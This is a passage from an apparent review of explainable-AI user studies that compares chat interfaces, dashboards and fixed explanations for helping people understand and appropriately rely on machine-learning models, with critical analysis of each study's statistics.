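The reliability of a measure is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. The rest is noise, such as lucky guesses and careless clicks. If the noise in the rating is unrelated to the noise in the test, then

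observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of test)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the rating has a reliability of 0.8, and the test has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be about

0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6 × 0.632 ≈ 0.38

Much of the weakness of the 0.38 correlation comes from the test, though a researcher could easily misread it as a sign that people are poor judges of their own understanding. Short tests are especially prone to this problem because luck affects their scores more. Doubling the length of this test with similar questions would raise its reliability from 0.5 to about 0.67 and the observed correlation to about 0.44.

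Small samples add uncertainty. With 60 participants, an observed correlation of 0.38 is compatible with true values from about 0.14 to 0.58. Two studies of the same interface could therefore report very different correlations by chance.

Noise does not explain every weak result. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.05 would correspond to a true one of only about 0.08. Researchers also need to know the reliabilities to make the correction. Estimating the reliability of a single rating usually requires asking the same people twice, which few researchers would do in a short online study.

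The formula can also overstate how well participants judge their own understanding. If some are tired, for example, they may give low ratings and do badly on the test, which raises the correlation even if nobody is a good judge.

### What ratings are good for

Whether people use a tool depends partly on how they feel about it. A doctor who finds an explanation confusing may stop opening it, even if a test would show that she learned from it. A hospital choosing software has good reason to ask for her opinion, but it should ask directly about ease of use and usefulness and not treat the answers as evidence of understanding.

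Developers can also use ratings to find out which questions an interface leaves unanswered, as long as the ratings aren't averaged into a single number. If loan officers report that they know which features mattered but not what would change the decision, the developers should consider adding counterfactual explanations. *Measures for explainable AI* lists ten questions that lead people to want an explanation, which could serve as a starting point for the rating items. One is "How do I avoid the failure modes?", which a list of SHAP values doesn't answer.

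Open comments add detail that neither ratings nor tests provide, such as which changes users want. Chromik and colleagues asked six of their moderated participants to think aloud. All six noticed that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. Some wanted the interface to group similar loan requests and show examples of interactions. Two wanted to sort the requests by SHAP value.

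Repeated ratings may help users as well as researchers. Most participants agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding (85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group). One participant expected to understand the model much better on a second attempt. Chromik and colleagues didn't give anyone a second attempt, so it is unknown whether people who discover gaps in their understanding go on to fill them.

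## Experiments comparing chat with dashboards

One of the oldest comparisons, from 2022, is also the most favourable to chat. Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel, their system for typed questions, against explainerdashboard, the seven-tab dashboard described earlier. A later study by He and colleagues compared a chat and a dashboard that were much more alike, and found much smaller differences.

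### Looking up answers with TalkToModel

Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists and medical scribes. All but two had no experience with machine learning beyond reading about it. They also recruited 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning, whom they call professionals. Both interfaces explained the same model, a set of boosted decision trees that predicts diabetes.

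Every participant answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with each interface. The two sets covered similar topics with different patients and values. The researchers randomised which set went with which interface, and which interface came first.

| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Top features for a group | Which three features matter most for people over 30 with a body mass index above 35? |
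| One feature's rank for one patient | How does age rank for patient 188? |
| Number of errors of one kind | How many people does the model wrongly predict to have diabetes? |
| What-if | How likely is diabetes for patient 293 if their body mass index falls by five? |
| Two features compared for one patient | Does glucose matter more than age for patient 49? |

People could also choose "could not determine". Slack and colleagues report the share of questions that people answered and the share of those answers that were right. The last column is the product of the two, which is the share of all questions that people got right.

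| Group and interface | Answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The healthcare workers and the machine learning professionals both answered far more questions correctly with TalkToModel, the chat interface, than with the dashboard, and they answered faster. Training in machine learning didn't help people use the dashboard, since the professionals got slightly fewer questions right with it than the healthcare workers did. The professionals also seem not to have noticed their mistakes. While working through the questions, they rated themselves about equally confident with both interfaces, although more than a third of their dashboard answers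 were wrong and none of their TalkToModel answers were.

At the end, participants compared the two interfaces directly. The table shows how many agreed that TalkToModel was better.

| Statement about TalkToModel | Healthcare workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to use | 82% | 85% |
| More confident in my answers | 78% | 69% |
| Faster | 84% | 85% |
| More likely to use it in future | 73% | 54% |

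The professionals were the least enthusiastic about using it again, and only 7 of the 13 preferred it. One wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data and reach their own conclusion than get an answer within seconds.

Participants had the interface open while they answered, so the experiment measured how well they could find information, not whether they could predict the model's output after closing the chat.

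The questions also suited the chat, because most of them translate into a single TalkToModel query. On the dashboard, a user who wanted to rank the features for one patient had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features. Slack and colleagues found that 47% of the healthcare workers' dashboard mistakes, and 44% of the professionals', came from two questions about the most important features for individual predictions. But each set of five questions included two about feature importance for one patient. If those are the two they mean, an even spread of mistakes would have put 40% there, so people apparently had trouble with the rest of the dashboard too.

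One type of question may have been unfair to dashboard users. The default importance ranking in explainerdashboard covers all test cases, so it isn't obvious how they could use it to rank the features for people over 30 with a high body mass index. Slack and colleagues write that all the questions were straightforward to answer with both interfaces, but they don't explain how dashboard users could have answered this one.

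Results for the same chat system can also vary widely between experiments. In the SimXAI experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, laypeople using the original TalkToModel correctly answered only 59% of the questions they attempted, compared with 92% for Slack and colleagues' healthcare workers. One reason may be that some SimXAI questions required a follow-up, while every question in the dashboard comparison could stand alone. The newer SimXAI chat did much better and needed fewer turns, so a current chat might beat the 2022 dashboard by more than TalkToModel did. However, the SimXAI experiment had no dashboard group.

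### A closer match between chat and dashboard

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the two interfaces were more alike. The dashboard had a page for each of the five explanation methods, and the basic chat had a button for each of the five matching questions. Both groups of users chose from the same five options, so nobody had to phrase a question or search through tabs of charts.

Participants judged ten loan applications. For each one, they first read the applicant's details, decided whether the person was creditworthy, and named the three features that had influenced them most. They then saw the AI's advice, with or without explanations, and could change both their decision and the features they had named. Those with explanations had to open at least two before moving on. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each correct final decision.

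| Group | What people saw along with the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Control | No explanation |
| Dashboard | One page for each explanation method |
| Scripted chat | Buttons for the five questions |
| Personalised chat | The same buttons, plus messages about the features the user had named |
| Language-model chat | Answers to typed questions from GPT-4, which ran the methods and wrote about the results |

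After showing the SHAP values, for example, the personalised chat told users how their own three features compared. This was meant to make them weigh their reasons against the model's.

He et al. chose applications on which the AI was right 70% of the time. In a pilot study, 20 people judged the same applications without advice and were right about 60% of the time, so the advice was accurate enough to help most people.

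The 306 participants came from an initial experiment and a later follow-up. Aishwarya's master's thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (2023), reported results for the first four groups, which included 245 people. Aishwarya and colleagues then added a fifth group, which used the language-model chat, as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. They describe all participants as randomly assigned, but random assignment can only have covered groups that were recruiting at the same time. People in the fifth group may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the interface.

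### Did chat users understand the model better?

Before collecting data, He and colleagues predicted that chat users would understand the AI better than dashboard users. They report finding no support for this hypothesis. Their results therefore don't support the statement in their abstract that, compared with the dashboard, the chat "can bring about a better understanding of the AI system among users".

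The thesis gives averages that the paper leaves out. The first row below is the nDCG score, which measures how well people's three features matched the SHAP ranking. The other rows are ratings from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Control | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Personalised chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the SHAP ranking (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "The explanations improved my understanding of the influential features" | – | 4.09 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
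| "I can understand why the system provided specific explanations" | – | 4.13 | 3.95 | 4.03 |
| "My understanding improved over the tasks" | – | 3.93 | 4.06 | 4.03 |

(The statements are shortened.) None of the differences between the dashboard and the two chats is statistically significant. The scripted chat scored slightly higher on two of the ratings and the dashboard on the third. On the only objective measure, the three averages are the same to two decimal places. With about 61 people in each group, a true gap of more than about 0.03 between the dashboard and the scripted chat is unlikely. The explanations brought people's features closer to the model's, but whether they came from a dashboard or a chat made no difference.

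Aishwarya reports in the thesis abstract that the two interfaces did not differ significantly in understanding, trust or reliance. The paper's abstract has had more influence. For example, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites He and colleagues, together with two other studies, as evidence of "higher objective understanding and trust than static interfaces". The loan experiment in that cited work showed no significant advantage over the dashboard on either measure.

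The claim that chat increases trust has a similar problem. People who saw explanations rated the AI as easier to understand and predict than the control group did. The average ratings were 3.67 for the dashboard, 3.78 for the scripted chat, 3.79 for the personalised chat and 3.18 for the control group. The differences between the dashboard and the chats were not significant, so the thesis treats the hypothesis as unsupported, while the paper counts the chats' small lead as partial support.

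Chat didn't engage people more either, although He et al. had expected it to help that way. On a five-point engagement questionnaire, the dashboard averaged 3.33, the scripted chat 3.20 and the language-model chat 3.44, and none of the differences was significant. This may be because clicking a button labelled with a question doesn't feel much like a conversation.

The language-model group, whose chat was most like a real conversation, did worst on objective understanding. Their three features matched the SHAP ranking significantly less well than those of the dashboard group or either scripted-chat group. This is surprising because they opened the SHAP explanations more often than the scripted-chat users did. One possible reason is that GPT-4's text drew attention away from the ranking or described it inaccurately, as the language model in Feustel and colleagues' experiment did. Because He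 and colleagues didn't check the text for errors, their results can't confirm this.

Aishwarya also examined people's first decisions, made before seeing any advice or explanation for that applicant, because these better reflect what people had learned from earlier applications. In both scripted-chat groups, first decisions agreed with the AI more often than in the control group, and people's features were closer to the SHAP ranking. The dashboard group's features were not significantly closer than the control group's.

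Aishwarya takes this as a sign that chat helps people learn in passing. The evidence is weak, because the dashboard and chat groups didn't differ significantly from each other in how well their features matched. An advantage that is statistically significant in one group and just short of significance in another could easily be the same size in both. First decisions that resemble the AI's may also include its mistakes.

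### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

He and colleagues also tested whether people knew when to follow the AI. Their two measures covered only cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's advice.

- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their first decision.

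Suppose the loan officer disagrees with the AI on six applications. The AI is right about four of them, and she changes her mind on three of those four, so her RAIR is 3/4 = 0.75. She is right about the other two but switches to the AI's answer on one, so her RSR is 1/2 = 0.50. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who never does scores 0 and 1. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores 1 on both.

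| Group | RAIR | RSR | Agreement with the AI | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.35 | 0.57 | 74% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 86% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 89% | 67% |
| Personalised chat | 0.52 | 0.26 | 85% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 0.48 | 0.11 | 89% | 63% |

All four explanation interfaces made people less likely to keep a correct first decision. RSR was 0.57 in the control group, which saw no explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the language-model chat. All the drops from the control group were statistically significant, as was the difference between the dashboard and the language-model chat. The dashboard and the scripted chat didn't differ significantly in RSR or RAIR. Only the scripted chat had a significantly higher RAIR than the control group.

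RSR is a rough measure here because the AI was wrong only three times, so each person's score depends on at most three decisions. Someone whose first decision was wrong in all three cases has no score. If the researchers entered a zero for such people, the averages in the table are too low.

Agreement and accuracy offer a check that avoids this problem. There were only two possible decisions on each application, and the AI was right about seven and wrong about three. If a person ends up accepting R pieces of right advice and W pieces of wrong advice, then

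agreement = (R + W) / 10

accuracy = (R + 3 − W) / 10

For the control group, agreement of 0.74 and accuracy of 0.62 give R = 5.3 and W = 2.1. The same calculation for each group shows how much of each kind of advice people finally accepted. The percentages are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 76% | 70% |
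| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% |
| Personalised chat | 85% | 85% |
| Language-model chat | 87% | 93% |

People accepted most of the wrong advice even without explanations, often because they had made the same mistake themselves. Explanations led them to accept more advice, both right and wrong. With the dashboard, they accepted about 10 percentage points more of the right advice and 15 more of the wrong advice. Accuracy still rose slightly, because the AI was right more often than wrong, but the differences between the five groups were not significant.

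Users of the language-model chat accepted about as much right advice as dashboard users but more wrong advice. They were the only group that accepted a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice. This is the experiment's clearest difference between a chat and a dashboard, although it involves the group that joined later.

The personalised chat was meant to prevent over-reliance by making people think about their own reasons, but it didn't significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat. Reminding people which features they had chosen apparently wasn't enough to make them question the advice.

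### Was an illusion of understanding to blame?

He and colleagues blame the over-reliance on the illusion of explanatory depth, and they think the more fluent language-model chat strengthened that illusion. They didn't measure the illusion directly, so this is an interpretation.

Some of their data fit the idea. People who rated their understanding of the features higher tended to defer to the AI more, whether or not it was right. They agreed with it more often (a correlation of 0.254) and were less likely to keep a correct first decision (−0.293), and their final decisions were no more accurate (0.045).

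A general tendency to trust automated systems seems to explain only a small part of the link between ratings and RSR. More trusting participants rated their understanding higher (correlation 0.344) and kept fewer correct first decisions (−0.186), but adjusting for trust with the standard partial correlation formula weakens the link only from −0.29 to about −0.25.

The illusion account fits the language-model group less well. If its users accepted the most wrong advice because they had the strongest illusion, they should have felt that they understood the AI especially well. Instead, they rated it as less understandable and predictable than the other explanation groups did, and trusted it less, although these differences weren't significant. Their confidence in their final decisions also rose over the first few applications and then fell, which He and colleagues interpret as people correcting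 their overconfidence.

He et al. also use the word "illusion" for two different mistakes. A loan officer may overestimate how well she understands the model or how good the model is. She could make the second mistake without the first, admitting that she doesn't understand how the model works but still following it because a system that can produce five kinds of explanation seems competent.

A simpler possibility for the language-model chat is that people treated GPT-4 as a second adviser. The 61 users sent 1,946 messages, about three for each application. Around 40% were based on the suggested questions, but people also asked for opinions, such as whether the applicant seemed creditworthy. If GPT-4 mostly defended the AI's advice, a user who disagreed would have felt outnumbered. Counting how often GPT-4 defended wrong advice, and how often users then accepted it, would help to test this.

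### A drone study with the same reliance figures

A more recent paper, by a different team from the one behind SimXAI, appears to confirm the reliance results. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people with experience of AI checked alerts from a classifier that looks for cyberattacks on drones. One group had no explanations, one had a dashboard, and one had a chat in which a Llama language model ran the explanation methods and summarised the results. The dashboard and the chat used the same methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals. Everyone checked the same 20 alerts, and the classifier was right about 14 of them.

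Participants rated the chat slightly higher than the dashboard, with averages of 4.10 versus 3.90 for the usefulness and clarity of the explanations, 3.78 versus 3.68 for understanding, and 4.23 versus 4.20 for trust. The researchers report no significance tests for these differences. Participants also took a knowledge test at the end, but the paper does not include a separate score for it, so the experiment provides no evidence about objective understanding.

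The reliance figures should not count as a second result, because nearly all of them are identical to those in the loan experiment.

| Measure | Drone study: control, dashboard, chat | Loan experiment: control, dashboard, language-model chat | Test statistic H in both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74, 0.86, 0.89 | 0.74, 0.86, 0.89 | 33.66 |
| Switching after disagreement | 0.31, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.31, 0.57, 0.57 | 19.14 |
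| RAIR | 0.35, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.48 | 11.01 |
| RSR | 0.57, 0.29, 0.11 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.11 | 38.26 |
| Accuracy | 0.62, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.65, 0.63 | 9.09 |

The standard deviations for all 15 averages also match. Only the average accuracies for the dashboard and the chat differ, and both are higher in the drone study.

Two separate experiments could not plausibly produce this match by chance. In the loan experiment, He and colleagues calculated each H statistic from five groups of about 61 people, while the drone study compared three groups of 19 on a different task. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the match in their drone paper or cite the loan experiment. Until they explain it, their conclusion that chat encourages over-reliance adds nothing to the earlier evidence, and readers should treat their ratings with caution too.

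### What five healthcare users wanted

Barbu and colleagues reported the newest of these comparisons in October 2026. Their study was far smaller than the loan experiment, but participants typed questions freely and used both interfaces. It is useful mostly for what participants wrote and said about the interfaces. The researchers recruited ten people and excluded five, mainly because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or of being written just for the payment. The other five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and students of public health and physiotherapy.

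Participants compared the Explainability Assistant, the function-calling chat described earlier, with explainerdashboard. They answered six questions with each interface, then rated it from 1 to 5. On ease of use, clarity and how well they understood the system, the median participant rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard. Nobody found the chat harder to use or understand. Ratings of trust and willingness to use the interface in future showed no such difference. The participant with the most clinical experience rated both interfaces the same on every measure.

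The test answers were more mixed. With both interfaces, all five participants correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of a hypothetical change. The largest difference arose because all five confused local and global rankings when they used the dashboard, as described earlier. Two said they weren't sure which ranking the question meant.

The chat caused a different confusion, between the language model and the classifier. When Barbu and colleagues asked what kind of model made the predictions, four participants correctly described the decision tree, but the fifth answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite". That language model interpreted participants' questions and had no part in predicting heart disease. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the predictions by what they know about chatbots, for example by worrying that the classifier invents facts. The mistake also makes the ratings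 harder to interpret, since a person who reports understanding how "the system" works may mean the chatbot.

Dashboard users had to describe the data set instead of answering a question about the model, and two of them couldn't find the information. Because the questions were different for each interface, the answers can't show which one explains the model better.

The researchers interviewed three participants, and all three wanted both interfaces in one tool. One suggested adding a chat panel to the dashboard, and another suggested putting parts of the dashboard into the chat. Two also wanted the chat to keep a visible record of earlier questions, as ChatGPT does. The third thought a dashboard suited a clinic better because it shows the expertise of the person using it.

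Some of their complaints were about the model's inputs and would apply to any interface. One participant pointed out that family doctors in Estonia don't have access to one of the measurements the classifier uses, and that they record cholesterol in different units.

Barbu and colleagues conclude that chat should complement dashboards, not replace them. Three participants wanted a combined tool, and their reasons are sensible, since the chat is good at picking out the relevant patient and the dashboard shows several views at once. But their preference doesn't show that a combined tool would improve understanding. Putting the dashboard's charts beside the chat's answer might also bring back the confusion between local and global rankings. Barbu and colleagues plan to build and test a combined tool.

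Barbu and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work in which people without machine-learning expertise preferred chat to dashboards, citing TalkToModel and a 2025 study by Samimi and colleagues. Only TalkToModel supports the contrast. As Barbu and colleagues describe it, the second study tested a chat with charts for diabetes risk on 30 healthcare professionals and reported that conversation helped them understand the model's assessments, but it did not compare the chat with a dashboard that offered the same explanations.

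## Experiments comparing dialogue with fixed explanations

People choose what to look at in both dashboards and chats, so comparing the two can't show whether choosing helps them learn. Other experiments compare people who ask questions with people who read a fixed text. For example, one loan officer might get a page with seven explanations of a decision, while another gets seven buttons that each show one of those explanations. If the officer with the buttons later predicts the model's decisions more accurately, the available content can't explain the difference.

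Few experiments distinguish between the possible reasons why asking questions might help. People may think harder about an answer they chose to get, or they may just read less at a time. A conversation can also supply facts that the fixed explanation left out, in which case a better fixed explanation might work equally well.

### Clicking questions or reading a report

The experiment by Mindlin and colleagues comes closest to the example of the two officers. Their model was a random forest that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group clicked preset questions and read the answers in a chat window. The other group read a report that listed all the answers in the same order.

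| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Which attributes matter most for this person? | LIME |
| Which matter least? | LIME |
| How strong is each attribute's influence? | LIME |
| What would have to differ to switch the prediction? | Counterfactual explanations from DiCE |
| What has to stay the same to keep the prediction? | Anchor |
| What happens if one attribute changes and the rest stay fixed? | The model's output for the edited case, as in an ICE curve |
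| How are an attribute's values distributed? | Statistics on the data set |

Participants took the same test about ten people at the start and the end, without explanations. In between, they completed ten rounds with edited versions of those people. In each round they made a guess, saw the model's prediction and the explanations, and then predicted the output for a further edited version.

The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed 107 of them, 53 who clicked questions and 54 who read the report. The question group did better on the final test. The published paper gives a Mann–Whitney U of 998, and the preprint by Mindlin and colleagues gives about 1,003. Here U is the number of pairs in which the report reader scored higher than the question user, out of all 2,862 possible pairs, with each tie counted as half. The question user therefore scored higher in about 65% of pairs, counting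 ties the same way. Two equal groups would give 50%, and the published figure for the first test was within two percentage points of that.

The reported p-value of 0.004 fits a one-sided test, which tests for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still good evidence of a difference. The advantage is moderate, and many readers did better than many question users. Because U depends only on who scored higher, it doesn't measure how many more of the ten cases the question group got right.

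The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or in how confident they were in their final predictions. People who clicked questions apparently learned more without noticing it, so a study that had collected only ratings would have found no benefit.

The predictions that the question group and the report readers made straight after the explanations also did not differ significantly. Perhaps both groups could apply what they had just read, but the question group remembered more of it later. According to the preprint, report readers often gave the same predictions at the end as at the start, which suggests many of them learned little from the reports.

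This leaves open whether choosing questions helped or the report was just too long. Readers faced the full set of answers ten times in a row, and some may have started to skim. To test this, researchers could give each reader the same answers, in the same order, that one person who chose questions had seen. If those readers did as well as the people who chose, the benefit would come from reading less rather than from choosing. Mindlin and colleagues also don't report how long each group spent on the explanations.

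The results are also uncertain because the researchers excluded 93 people, nearly half of those they recruited. They dropped people who didn't finish, failed the attention checks or rushed. They also added a meaningless attribute, "work-life balance", which the explanations always ranked last, and dropped anyone who gave it as a reason for a choice in the final test. Dropping people for what they did after using an interface can undo the balance that random assignment creates. For example, if more report readers than question users cited work-life balance, removing them would have made the report look better than it was. The paper doesn't report how many people each rule removed from each group, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

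The choice of data may matter too. In an earlier trial with 80 computer science students, the model predicted diabetes from medical measurements. Some students looked up the medical terms online or guessed, and they had trouble remembering numerical thresholds from one case to the next. The researchers therefore switched to the income data, in which most attributes are familiar categories such as occupation. Asking questions might help less, or more, when people don't understand the model's inputs.

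### What the best learners asked

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 best and 15 worst learners among the people who clicked questions. The best learners asked more questions, especially about what would happen if one attribute changed and, to a lesser extent, about how an attribute's values were distributed. They typically began with the most important attributes and then looked at single ones, while the worst learners more often went straight to single attributes.

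People chose their own questions, so the pattern may only show what attentive people do. It is not enough reason for an interface to steer everyone through the same sequence. Someone who wants to do well will probably ask more questions and also concentrate harder on the answers, and people who already have a rough idea of the model know better which attribute to ask about next. Researchers would have to assign the sequence at random to find out whether the sequence itself helps.

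The figures behind the pattern are also inconsistent. The published paper reports a correlation of 0.51 between final understanding and the number of questions about single attributes, a figure it gets by combining two types of question. The preprint, which has the same 107 participants, reports no significant correlation between questions and understanding. The two versions also define the best learners differently, one by final score and the other by improvement. The published paper describes its 15 best learners as the top 15%, although they are 28% of the group.

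Both the best and worst learners rated the question about changing one attribute as the least useful. If that question did help the best learners, they didn't realise it, and a designer who removed it because of its low rating would have removed a useful question.

### A chatbot or a written guide to the same charts

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested typed questions instead of buttons. Their model predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day. It added up a separate contribution from each feature, so charts of those contributions show its actual calculation rather than an approximation.

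All 42 participants used the same charts. About half could ask a language-model chatbot for help, and it could query the prediction model to answer. The others could open a panel of written questions and answers about how to read the charts. The researchers based the panel on questions from a pretest and on the topics they had designed the chatbot to cover.

The researchers deliberately weakened the model by training it on only part of the data. This raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and caused some implausible behaviour, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw how far off the model's predictions and their own had been. They then made predictions for new cases and answered 16 multiple-choice questions, eight on how the model behaved and eight on where its largest errors were.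 By then, they no longer had access to the chatbot or the written guide.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written guide | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about its errors answered correctly | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model alone |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. The chatbot group scored three percentage points higher on an eight-question test, or about a quarter of a question, and the group with the written guide did slightly better on rental predictions. A sample of 42 people is too small to rule out a moderate difference, so Kruschel and colleagues are too confident when they write that they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the results substantially.

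Both groups predicted rentals better than the weakened model did, but this doesn't show that they understood the model. People know that few others cycle in a gale, and participants learned a good deal about how many bikes to expect from the feedback on 16 cases. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate participants' knowledge of the model from their intuition about bikes or from simple rules they learned during the experiment. The study also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the charts helped.

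The researchers suggest that participants may have used the chatbot too little, the task may have been too simple to raise many questions, or the charts may already have explained enough. For the full study, they plan to add a group without assistance and a model that people can't inspect directly, and to vary the charts and the feedback separately.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Mindlin and colleagues' result. People with the written guide could open the panel when they wanted help, so they also had some choice about what to read. If the benefit in the income experiment came from choosing, or from reading a little at a time, a written guide like this could help about as much as a chatbot.

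### A human expert behind the chat window

The largest benefits of conversation come from experiments where the fixed text contained much less information than the conversation. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) recruited 120 students and staff from a university. Half chatted about an explanation with what they believed was an automated system, though a human expert typed the answers. The other half read a page about the explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

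The models were neural networks that classify photographs, far larger than the tabular classifiers in most of these studies. Each participant saw explanations from either LIME, which outlined the parts of a photograph that mattered most to the network's answer, or Grad-CAM, which coloured them as a heatmap.

For each of five photographs in the test, participants saw three networks that gave the same answer but had different explanations, and chose the one they expected to be most accurate on new photographs. Guessing would get a third of the choices right. In one example, all three networks recognised a Siamese cat. The best one relied on both the head and the body, while another relied partly on the background. Participants took the same test before and after the conversation or the reading.

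| Explanation and group | Right choices, before and after | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 |

With either kind of explanation, people who had a conversation improved on the objective test by 12 percentage points more than readers did, a statistically significant difference equal to 0.6 of a photograph out of five. The researchers had picked photographs for which the more accurate networks also had the more sensible explanations. The test therefore measures whether people can interpret an explanation that contains a clue, not whether they could reliably pick the better of two networks in practice.

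Self-rated understanding also rose more after a conversation than after reading, by 1.24 points for LIME and 0.93 points for Grad-CAM. But the ratings were a poor guide to who could do the task. After their conversations, the LIME group made the right choice about half the time and the Grad-CAM group 92% of the time, yet their average ratings differed by only 0.13 points. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can find a heatmap easy to use while still unsure how the method works, so the test and the rating may have measured different things.

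Participants asked 397 questions in the conversations, which showed what the written page had failed to explain. Only 16 were about reading the picture, such as what the colours meant. The rest ranged from what a deep learning model is to how LIME finds the important regions. Several people took "heatmap" literally and thought the network recognised animals by their body heat. One of them wondered how this could work, since animals in a photograph don't give off heat. Others thought LIME was part of the classifier. Similarly, one of Barbu and colleagues' participants mistook the chat's language model for the model that predicted heart disease.

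An expert can correct such a mistake as soon as it appears, but a writer has to foresee it, which the researchers admit they often failed to do. Once they know about the confusion, though, they could add a sentence to the page saying that the colours have nothing to do with temperature. The two groups spent about the same time but received different information, so the experiment shows that an expert's answers help, but not that people need dialogue to get them. The researchers could have tested whether dialogue is necessary by giving readers the transcript of someone else's conversation.

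### Replacing the expert with a language model

Zhang and a partly different team then replaced the expert with a chatbot called EMCEE, described in *Conversational Explanations*. They built it by training LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles both text and images, on conversations the model had generated itself. A separate program filtered out answers it classified as false, but its classifications were correct only about 80% of the time.

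The experiment had 60 participants in three equal groups. One chatted with EMCEE, another chatted with the original LLaVA-1.5, and the third read for 15 minutes. The task was again to pick the most accurate of three networks from their explanations. The researchers added SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which scores each pixel by how strongly it affects the output as a blank image gradually changes into the real one. With these added methods, each combination of group and method had only five people.

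The first table shows the share of right choices before and after.

| Method | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% → 32% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 52% |
| Grad-CAM | 80% → 84% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 92% |
| Integrated Gradients | 20% → 24% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 44% |
| SHAP | 44% → 48% | 48% → 60% | 48% → 80% |
| Average | 45% → 47% | 46% → 54% | 46% → 67% |

EMCEE users improved by an average of 21 percentage points, or about one photograph out of five, compared with 8 points for LLaVA-1.5 users and 2 for readers. Improvement differed significantly between the three groups. The figures for single methods are much less certain. The rise from 48% to 80% with SHAP, for instance, comes from only five people, who together went from 12 correct choices out of 25 to 20.

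For LIME and Grad-CAM, which both experiments covered, EMCEE users improved by an average of 14 points more than readers. This is close to the 12 points for human experts, but the 14-point figure comes from ten EMCEE users and ten readers.

The second table shows how well people said they understood the explanations, from 1 to 7.

| Method | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.6 → 4.4 | 4.0 → 4.8 | 4.2 → 5.2 |
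| Grad-CAM | 4.0 → 4.0 | 4.0 → 4.8 | 4.0 → 5.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.8 → 4.0 | 3.8 → 4.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 |
| SHAP | 4.2 → 4.0 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 3.8 → 5.6 |
| Average | 4.15 → 4.10 | 3.90 → 4.70 | 3.90 → 5.20 |

The ratings rose in the same order as the scores, but not in proportion. LLaVA-1.5 users' ratings rose about 60% as much as EMCEE users' ratings, while their scores rose less than 40% as much. With so few people this is only a hint, but it is what one would expect if conversation makes people feel better informed even when the answers teach them less. EMCEE users who saw Integrated Gradients ended with an average rating of 4.6, above the middle of the scale, although they chose correctly only 44% of the time.

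Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and judged about 83% of EMCEE's and 72% of LLaVA-1.5's to be factually correct. At that rate, an EMCEE user who asked a dozen questions would have read about two wrong answers. LLaVA-1.5 was already an old model when the experiment appeared in 2025, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

Trust in the explanations also rose after conversations with EMCEE and with the human experts, but neither experiment tested whether people trusted the explanations only when they should. This is worth testing because *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (2023) reports an experiment with an automated financial adviser in which explanations in dialogue form made users trust the recommendations more, sometimes to their detriment. Feature-based explanations didn't improve understanding compared with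 no explanation.

### Questions about conflicting plans

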